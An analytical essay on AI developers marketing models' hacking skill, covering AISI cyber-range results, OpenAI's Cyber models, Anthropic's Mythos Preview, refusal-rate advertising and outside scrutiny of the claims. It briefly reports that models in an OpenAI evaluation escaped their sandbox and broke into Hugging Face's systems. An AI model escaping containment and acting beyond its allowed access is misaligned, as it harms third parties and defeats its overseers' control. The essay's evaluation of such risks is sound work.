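# Should AI developers advertise dangerous capabilities such as hacking skill?

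## What counts as marketing a dangerous capability?

Companies that build large AI models test how well those models can break into computer systems, and use the results to help decide how tightly to control a model before releasing it. In 2026 several of these companies also began to sell models on their hacking skill, mainly to security teams that defend networks, and the same test results began to appear in both safety documents and sales material. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, were both looking for ways to expand their security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Part of the disagreement over whether developers should advertise hacking skill is about which statements count as advertising.

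### Basic terms

Hacking is a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve both protection and harm. In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to break into its own network and explain how they got in. A thief can take the same steps. In its April 2026 safety report on the model GPT-5.5, OpenAI named penetration testing as one kind of work that defenders need and attackers can misuse.

An AI model can have impressive skills that aren't dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains what a firewall is changes little for a criminal, but one that can get past the firewall means the criminal no longer has to find a person who can.

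A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the launch post for a security model, describes a case in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit would be a script that uses the large number as a position in a list to read or overwrite memory past the list's end. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit take different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

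A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not it would agree to do it for a user. In a common kind, the capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable system, and the model passes if it breaks in and retrieves the text. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5.5 both the launch version and a copy that refused less often.

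Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing budget. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published an example in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on six hacking tasks that would take a human expert roughly eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. When AISI removed the cap, it also solved the remaining task every time.

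A capability threshold is a level of dangerous skill that a developer sets in advance and that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI has two for hacking, High and Critical. A model would be Critical if it could plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, automatic filters, monitoring or vetting of users. OpenAI's August launch post shows how much refusals matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's main model that summer, completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the same model for vetted users, completed 95.0%. These percentages measure how often each model complied, but a careless reader could mistake them for measures of skill.

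Developers report all this in a system card, a document they publish with a model to describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not by itself carry out whole attacks on hardened (well-protected) targets.

### Training, measuring and publicising

A developer decides whether to train a model for a dangerous skill such as hacking, whether to measure that skill, and whether to publicise it. The debate often treats these as a single decision.

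Developers only partly choose whether to train hacking skill, because a model trained to program well also gains some ability to hack. CSIS says hacking skill has grown faster than other dangerous skills partly because developers train models heavily on code, where results are easy to check. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, however, OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-5.6 Sol further to find unknown flaws, link exploits into chains and refuse less. The new model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym, but lost to it on a harder one, ExploitBench, under the standard limit on the number of turns.

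Measuring hacking skill requires neither special training nor a product. AISI tests other organisations' models so that governments know how fast the skill is growing. But testing can itself be dangerous. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident is a reason to contain tests better, but it has no direct bearing on whether OpenAI should publish the scores on a sales page.

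A developer with a score can use it internally to choose safeguards, share it with a government institute, publish it in a system card, or advertise it to customers. Someone could consistently support OpenAI training GPT-5.6-Cyber for defenders and testing it but object to advertising the results, or oppose the training and still want every result made public. An objection to publicity therefore needs its own argument, although the decisions affect one another, since a score that wins customers gives the developer a reason to train for a higher one.

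### The forms a claim takes

A capability claim is any public statement by a developer about what its model can do. The system card is the most formal version. At a launch, developers usually compare the model with its rivals. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it claimed state-of-the-art results in cybersecurity and other fields, and better performance than competing frontier models.

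A demonstration gives the audience a specific example instead of a score. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find the V8 flaw and a second one that could be chained with it, reported both to Google, and then described the work in the launch post. The post also quotes a satisfied customer, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps. SpecterOps also helped AISI design and build its attack simulations, and it quotes AISI's thanks on its product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*. This shows how closely testing and selling are connected in this business, though none of it suggests that anyone skewed a test.

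Restricted release, the practice of offering a model only to selected users, can itself advertise the model's capabilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Whatever the purpose of the restriction, anyone who heard of it could infer that Anthropic thought the model unusually strong. Anthropic also estimated that it would take another company six to 18 months to release a model with similar skill. Governments could read this estimate as a warning about how long they had to prepare, while customers and investors could read it as a statement of Anthropic's lead.

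Public warnings often also serve as marketing. OpenAI opened its August post by warning of AI-driven attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale" and a narrowing window for defenders, then presented its products as the answer. An incident report is also a claim about capability. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it admitted a failure of containment and described models that could find and use a previously unknown vulnerability.

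A statement's audience, its placement, any ranking against rival models, and the caveats it omits are better guides than its form to whether it is promotional. Omitted caveats are probably the strongest sign, because a developer that wants only to inform has no reason to omit them except to save space. CSIS argues that evaluators should disclose the limitations of their results and not present surface-level scores as complete measures of real-world risk. The argument is about evaluation in general, but it applies more strongly when the reader is a customer who may never open the system card.

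Marketing a dangerous capability means presenting it as a reason to buy from, invest in or work for its developer. Whether a document does this is a matter of degree. In the GPT-5.6 system card, a safety document, OpenAI also encourages security professionals to apply for models with fewer safeguards. In the August launch post, a sales document, it admits that the new model did worse than its parent on some tests. Promotional performance figures may also be entirely accurate, and a security team choosing between tools has good reason to want them.

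### The Last Ones: from risk test to sales page

AISI built The Last Ones because capture-the-flag challenges test hacking skills one at a time, while a real attack strings together dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes it as a cyber range, a simulated company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The network's weaknesses are unpatched software, faulty settings and reused passwords, all of which are common. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

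In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all ten it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The number of completed attempts out of ten has since appeared in several places, and not always with the same value:

| Date (2026) | Where the figure appears | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
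|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | AISI, Mythos Preview evaluation | 3 | – | – |
| April | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | – | 1 | – |
| 30 April | AISI, as reported by Axios | 3 | 2 | – |
| May | AISI, post on the pace of progress | 6 (newer version) | 3 | – |
| July | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 system card | – | 2 | 7 |
| August | OpenAI, Daybreak product page | – | 2 | 7 |

AISI acknowledged that nobody defends the simulated network, that it lacks security tools real companies often run, and that the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. It concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside, and it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the test may understate the model's ability, because AISI stopped each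 run at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving. An attacker with more money might get further.

In August 2026, on the product page for Daybreak, its line of security products, OpenAI put a single sentence under the heading "Frontier performance". It stated that GPT‑5.6 Sol had completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT‑5.5.

Both numbers match the GPT-5.6 system card of 9 July. There, OpenAI credited the results to AISI and included AISI's judgement that they apply to small networks with weak security, where the attacker already has access. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete Doing Life, another AISI range of similar overall difficulty but with antivirus software on every machine. The model reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI left all of this out of the product page, including AISI's name.

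The 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 was also out of date, since AISI had reported 3 of 10 in May. AISI attributed Mythos Preview's higher score in May to a newer version of that model, but it didn't explain the change in GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI didn't explain why it kept the earlier number. AISI may have run new attempts or tested a different copy of GPT-5.5, but neither organisation says so in the documents containing the figures.

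With ten attempts per model, a difference of one completion means little. Even the headline gap could be due to chance. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 7 against 2 would still appear about 7% of the time, and one at least as wide as 7 against 3 about 18% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples). GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the stronger model, since it also did better on AISI's expert-level challenges and reached the late steps of Doing Life more often, but ten attempts are too few to establish how much stronger it is.

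The Daybreak sentence is promotional because OpenAI addressed it to security professionals and prospective partners and made it the first of three selling points. It named no rival, and a comparison with Anthropic would have been less flattering, because AISI had by then recorded 6 of 10 for the newer Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's defence, the figures matched its published results, the caveats were in a public document, and most of the readers were professionals who know the difference between a simulation and a live network. These points do least to justify omitting Doing Life, because a company that wants a tool to probe its own defences would like to know how the model performs when defences are present, and OpenAI already had a result on that.

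By November 2026, OpenAI had rewritten its *Daybreak* page without the heading or the score. AISI had said in April that cyber ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and on 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to solve it, but OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded every time a run finished.

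## How have developers presented hacking skill, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Cyber?

In 2019 OpenAI withheld a model on the grounds that it was dangerous. By the summer of 2026 the company was advertising how often a model would agree to write attack code for approved customers. At OpenAI and Anthropic, most of that change happened between April and August 2026.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue almost any opening in plausible prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared malicious use. Instead, it released a technical paper and a smaller version with 117 million parameters.

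The dangers OpenAI had in mind for GPT-2 were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), not hacking. Only phishing has much to do with breaking into computers, and GPT-2 would have supplied the wording of the messages rather than any hacking technique. OpenAI did look to cybersecurity for a precedent, as a field where people have long debated whether to publish findings that attackers could use.

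OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding it would initially limit who could release a similar one and give people time to discuss the consequences.

In May 2019 OpenAI began what it called a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It published a version with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones, including the full model, with partners in AI and security. It judged that the 345-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and that many others could already build something like it. MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a revision of OpenAI's February position.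 According to the magazine, OpenAI later concluded that both the staging and the partnerships were worth repeating, partly because they had helped it anticipate misuse. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019.

The February post was also promotional. OpenAI claimed record scores on several language tests, including 63.24% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, up from the previous record of 59.23%. After the section on misuse, it told readers who were excited about cutting-edge language models that it was hiring. But the model was not for sale, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that it had picked the sample texts by hand, that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

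### Anthropic's 2023 statement and the Claude 3 dispute

Three of the seven people who signed the original GPT-2 post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It added: "we aim to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". Its example was the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022, used first for safety research, and began to release only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

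The sentence sets no limit on what Anthropic may show, since a company can think carefully about a demonstration and still go ahead. The same document gives Anthropic a reason to publicise danger. Anthropic wrote that if making AI safe proved close to impossible, its role would be to collect evidence and sound the alarm. It also considered it essential to develop compelling evidence if large models turned out to be very dangerous. A striking demonstration of hacking could therefore be what Anthropic wanted to avoid or the alarm it had promised to raise, and the 2023 text has no test for deciding which.

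People began to dispute Anthropic's restraint after it launched the Claude 3 models in March 2024 and presented the largest, Claude 3 Opus, as ahead of its competitors on most common benchmarks. Some people in the AI safety community thought this went against what they had understood Anthropic's strategy to be. In 2023, one reader of the *Core views* had reported hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front so that its research remained relevant, but without taking the lead and adding to the race. Critics argued that Anthropic had benefited from this impression and should face the consequences of abandoning it, even though its public wording had been vague. An employee replied that, before joining, they had never understood Anthropic to be ruling out advances in the state of the art, only to be thinking carefully about when to release.

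The defenders have the better case on the written record, because the 2023 text contains no promise to stay behind. What employees said privately is harder to settle because the accounts are second-hand. The argument shows how little the word "thoughtful" committed Anthropic to, although it was about general ability rather than hacking.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic made hacking skill the focus of a launch. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to secure important software, it wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". As evidence, it said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

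Anthropic described three of them, all of which the software's maintainers had already fixed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many others use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.
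- A chain of flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. With it, an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws that still needed fixing. A hash is a short code that is computed from a text but reveals nothing about it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company had the same text in April. This is a sensible way to make a claim checkable without helping attackers, but it doesn't prove that the flaws are as serious as Anthropic says.

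Anthropic also used benchmark scores. One benchmark, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known vulnerability in real open-source software. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview scored 83% with one attempt per task, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models had perfect scores on an older test, Cybench, which Anthropic no longer considered informative about the strongest models.

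Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview as a safety measure and did not plan to make the model generally available. It said it gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, a higher total than the roughly 40 Axios reported. The restricted release was also the start of a paid service. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to the public the following week.

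Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave a more specific explanation for the restriction in May. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post on Anthropic's research site, they wrote that the model's ability to build exploits was a main reason for the limited release. They were most worried that Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a "primitive", a small building block such as the power to overwrite one part of memory, and then combine several primitives into a complete attack. They called this ability a "step-change" over earlier models.

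Others soon repeated the claims. On launch day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud customers could use the model if they were admitted to the programme. AWS described "a fundamentally new model class" that could find sophisticated vulnerabilities and show that they were exploitable, with less guidance than earlier models needed. A day later, the venture investor Tunguz opened a post with the story of an Anthropic researcher who was eating a sandwich outside when the model emailed him about a successful exploit. Tunguz suggested that Mythos might take business from the software industry. Anthropic had also argued to governments that such skills were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

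### OpenAI's models for defenders

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described the model as "cyber-permissive", meaning that it refuses fewer security requests. It also advertised a new ability to reverse-engineer compiled software, which means working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI gave no benchmark score and did not mention Mythos.

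OpenAI took a different view of who should have such a model. It wanted to make defensive tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse, and it planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants would prove their identity and be judged by objective criteria, because OpenAI thought it wrong for a central authority to decide who may defend themselves. Readers could easily take this as a criticism of how Anthropic chose its partners. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, a blog entry with the same title as the OpenAI post it links to, Willison (2026) called the model OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos and found the announcement hard to follow. But OpenAI had launched Trusted Access in February, so at least part of the plan predated Mythos Preview.

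On 7 May OpenAI released the next model, a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a narrower audience of critical infrastructure defenders. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which was unusually frank for a product launch, OpenAI told customers that the preview was not meant to be significantly better at hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5, that it might do worse on some tests, and that most security teams should use GPT-5.5 with trusted access instead.

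OpenAI illustrated the preview's purpose by printing different versions' responses to the same requests. When asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When asked to run the attack against a live address, the trusted-access version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool, tested it on a practice system and recovered system details. Executives from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk supplied endorsements, most of them about GPT-5.5 or AI models in general.

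In June OpenAI began to compete openly on benchmark scores. It released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders on 22 June, and the model scored 85.6% on CyberGym. GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8% and Claude Mythos 5, the newer model in Anthropic's Mythos line, 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. GPT-5.5-Cyber also scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. OpenAI called it the most capable single model for finding and patching software flaws, according to the news site gentic.news, and claimed the lead on all the key security benchmarks.

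The lead over Mythos 5 was 1.8 percentage points. If both companies ran all 1,507 tasks, the difference was about 27 tasks, which is weak evidence of which model a security team would find more useful. Within seven weeks, OpenAI went from telling customers that a Cyber model was no great advance in skill to ranking its successor above a named rival.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber: selling a lower refusal rate

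The most prominent number at an OpenAI launch in August measured a model's willingness to carry out hacking requests. It came from OpenAI's own test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which includes requests such as building a chain of exploits, getting past a login check or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals security researchers had complained about, completed 57.3%. Sol completed only 2.0% even through Daybreak Blue, the access tier in which OpenAI switches off its external filters. So nearly all of Sol's refusals came from the model's own training, and OpenAI had to train a different version to remove them.

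The customers had good reason to complain, since Axios reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. A tester who has a client's permission to attack its network can't use a model that refuses to help, so the refusal rate may matter more to that tester than a few points on CyberGym. An advertisement that states the refusal rate is useful to such testers.

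The way OpenAI displayed the result is harder to defend. The request was for a Mac program that gets past the system's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. OpenAI put a green tick beside the model that complied and red crosses beside the three configurations that refused. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so someone who steals them may be able to enter the account without a password. Authorised testers sometimes need to show this to a client. In May, however, OpenAI had said its safeguards would continue to block activities including credential theft for trusted-access users. The approved customers for GPT-5.6-Cyber had a higher level of access, but a reader who saw only the ticks and crosses would conclude that refusing such a request is a failure.

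OpenAI also advertised findings in real software. Besides the Chrome flaws, it claimed at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and, in the core of a popular operating system, more than 400 that could give an attacker higher privileges. It named none of these products, presumably because the flaws still needed fixing, so outsiders could not check the counts. In the same post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which it put down to shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also led on ExploitBench, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit from 300 turns to 600.

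OpenAI said in the launch post that the model had reached its High threshold but not Critical. It published this sales material before the full safety document, a system card it promised "at a later date".

### Skill from general progress and skill from special training

Anthropic and OpenAI gave different explanations for their models' hacking skill. Anthropic wrote in its red-team report, as quoted by Tunguz, that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these abilities and that they had followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. It said something similar about Claude Opus 5 in July. OpenAI trained its Cyber models for security work, although the aims of that training varied.

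| Model (2026) | Developer's account of the training | Hacking skill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | No explicit training for hacking | Well above Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Extra training for security skills and fewer refusals | No score at launch |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April | Included efforts to reduce hacking skill | Below Mythos Preview, similar to Opus 4.6 |
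| GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, May | Extra training mainly for fewer refusals | No significant gain over GPT-5.5 intended |
| Claude Opus 5, July | No specific training for hacking | Above Opus 4.8, below Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | Extra training for exploit building, flaw finding and fewer refusals | Above GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, below it on others |

Buyers therefore can't learn much about a model from the name "Cyber". The May model with that name agreed to more requests, and the August model also had additional training in attack techniques. By then OpenAI had made such models a permanent product line. Its developer documentation, *Daybreak Red*, lists a single model name for its "most advanced purpose-trained cybersecurity models", which at that point pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

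Anthropic's account is plausible because hacking skill closely follows programming skill, but outsiders can't easily check it without the training data, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out training tasks that happened to involve security. The account also suits Anthropic, because it spares the company the accusation of building a hacking tool on purpose and implies that Mythos Preview is strong at everything else too. Even if the account is entirely true, Anthropic still decided how to describe the skill, who could use the model and what to charge.

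Anthropic was more precise about Opus 5, writing that any hacking skill "likely" came from general gains, and that the model had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A company that wants to check its own code may mostly need a model that can find the flaws.

Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a developer trying to reduce a model's hacking skill. When Anthropic launched the model in April, it disclosed in a parenthesis that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" this skill during training, meaning to lower it while keeping the model's other skills. Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything like Mythos more widely. The safeguards detected and blocked high-risk requests, and security professionals could apply to a Cyber Verification Program to use the model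 for legitimate work.

Anthropic did not say in the launch post whether the reduction had worked. It claimed a notable improvement over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, while the commentator Zvi concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card, that the two models were about equally good at hacking. If hacking skill normally rises with programming skill, a flat result suggests that the efforts held it back. But the programming gains may not have been the kind that help much with hacking, and Opus 4.6 already had a perfect score on Cybench, so that test could not show an increase. A fair test would compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the efforts. Until someone publishes that comparison, Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence that the method works, though it is evidence that a developer was willing to try it.

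### From Astra to GPT-6 Cyber

In early August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next main model. Axios wrote that Astra had "reached" critical hacking abilities in safety testing, but OpenAI said at the time only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not give Astra that rating until 1 September. OpenAI's earlier wording meant that its tests had not settled whether the model was at that level. A developer can make a cautious statement like this and still get the publicity of a stronger claim.

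In September Anthropic offered one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as its *System Card* (2026) explains. Fable, the version for general use, had extra safeguards that stopped it from doing certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. The two versions differed in their safeguards, whereas OpenAI had given GPT-5.6-Cyber additional training. In October, six months after introducing Mythos Preview to a chosen group, Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three access tiers, through which qualifying security professionals could apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks. The original Glasswing participants moved into one of these tiers.

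OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The press reported an ExploitGym score of 48.5%, against 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. The two scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI said in August that it was running a new internal version of ExploitGym. OpenAI reportedly also claimed that the model more often kept to the systems it had permission to test. In August it had advised customers to define those systems themselves, isolate the model and monitor it. After the Hugging Face break-in, buyers had reason to care about a model's restraint as well as its skill, so OpenAI had reason to advertise that restraint.

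### How the wording changed

OpenAI said it could "imagine" people using models like GPT-2 for fake news or phishing, but it reported no case in which anyone had. In 2026 both companies described what their models had already done, and gave details such as the age of the flaw, the name of the software or an official vulnerability number. The later claims are better evidence of danger because they describe specific results. That also makes them better advertisements, since a customer can picture the model finding a similar flaw in their own code.

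OpenAI also changed how it described safeguards. In 2019 it presented withholding GPT-2 as a precaution and the lost access as a drawback. In April 2026 it promised approved users "reduced friction around safeguards", and in August it described ways to "unlock" advanced capabilities. These descriptions are accurate for vetted defenders, but they also present safeguards as obstacles that select customers can pay or apply to remove, a common way to sell premium products.

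Developers expected others to match their models, and they treated this first as a reason to hold a model back and later as a reason for customers to sign up quickly. In 2019 OpenAI expected others to reproduce GPT-2 and concluded that a delay would give people time to think. In April 2026 Anthropic expected skills like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long and concluded that defenders had to start using the model at once. In August, OpenAI similarly wanted to get its models to trusted defenders "everywhere" before attackers had equivalents. Both companies still restricted their strongest hacking models.

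## Did the claims hold up when outsiders tested them?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed the model was far better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities and at turning them into exploits. Outsiders have since produced good evidence for the claim about exploits. The claim about finding vulnerabilities is harder to judge, because older and cheaper models could already find many of them, and the companies that used Mythos Preview also spent much more on looking.

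### Building exploits

The broadest outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks in June, most of them tests of exploit building, and combined the scores into one index. The index estimates each model's overall ability from the tests it has taken, adjusting for their difficulty. Epoch then compared the models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's main model that spring, was 2 to 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

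Mythos Preview was therefore very probably ahead of schedule, but by an uncertain amount. The two intervals overlap, so the index alone is weak evidence of a wide gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch's data are less independent than its analysis, because many of the scores came from OpenAI's system cards and one of the benchmarks was Anthropic's own.

Newer, harder benchmarks separate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 more clearly. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, a component of Chrome. The model gets a description of a flaw and tries to exploit it with the browser's standard defences switched on. It earns credit for each of 16 capabilities it reaches, up to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview reached that top level on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

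ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Standard defences are turned off, but the model gets no partial credit. It has to run code of its choosing and prove it by reading a secret piece of text. The benchmark's creators told Epoch that only 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited this way, so Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. Readers needed to know this to interpret the scores in OpenAI's launch posts. If OpenAI used the same tasks, the 39.5% it reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June would be about 61% of what is achievable, and the 48.5% it reported for GPT-6 Cyber in November would be about 75%.

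Some tests showed no gap between Mythos Preview and other models. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level challenges and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. People who doubted Anthropic often cited results like this. Epoch gave two explanations. Several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and several benchmarks were so nearly saturated that a better model could barely score higher. When AISI tested the April version on Cooling Tower, a second cyber range, the model finished 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model had finished any.

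Anthropic's own comparison had a more dramatic result. Its older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two fully working exploits for a version of Firefox, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The podcast host Wiblin cites these figures in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* as among the few direct comparisons available. The difference is too large to be luck, but Anthropic ran the test itself and it covered only one browser.

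However, the older model had some success too. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview built an attack on FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, without human help. The attack used a flaw in FreeBSD's network file-sharing code. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a sceptical blog post by flyingpenguin, reports that FreeBSD fixed the flaw on 26 March and that the security firm Calif.io publicly exploited it with Opus 4.6 three days later. This undermines any suggestion that only Mythos Preview could help build that exploit. It is weak evidence about the other claims, because Calif.io was working from a flaw that was already public, and one success doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 would succeed.

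### Finding vulnerabilities

No comparable set of benchmarks exists for finding flaws. Epoch could not identify a benchmark for searching source code that the best models hadn't saturated, so it counted published vulnerabilities instead. Compared with the 2025 baseline, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more High or Critical vulnerabilities in April and 262% more in May.

The timing is consistent with Mythos Preview being better at finding flaws, but also with more spending on the search. Anthropic provided Project Glasswing participants with usage credits worth up to $100 million, and OpenAI was funding similar work. A company that searches far more code will find more flaws even if its tools are no better. The published counts can't separate the two effects. That would require testing Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget.

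Firefox comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed about 25 security flaws a month through 2025 and 25 in January. It fixed about 65 a month in February and March, when it was using a search system with Opus 4.6, and 423 in April, of which 271 came from its search system running Mythos Preview. By Wiblin's rough estimate, the system and the older model more than doubled the monthly rate, and Mythos Preview alone accounted for about four times that higher number in April. Mozilla may also have searched harder that month, so the April increase may not be due to the model alone. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

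Other participants' reports are harder to interpret. CyberScoop reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published advisories for 26 catalogued vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. But the company had tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the total doesn't show which model was responsible for the increase.

The main counterexample is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, expected Mythos Preview to find a long list of flaws. It found one real, low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in curl, and Stenberg saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview went deeper than they had. He called the publicity around the model a marketing stunt.

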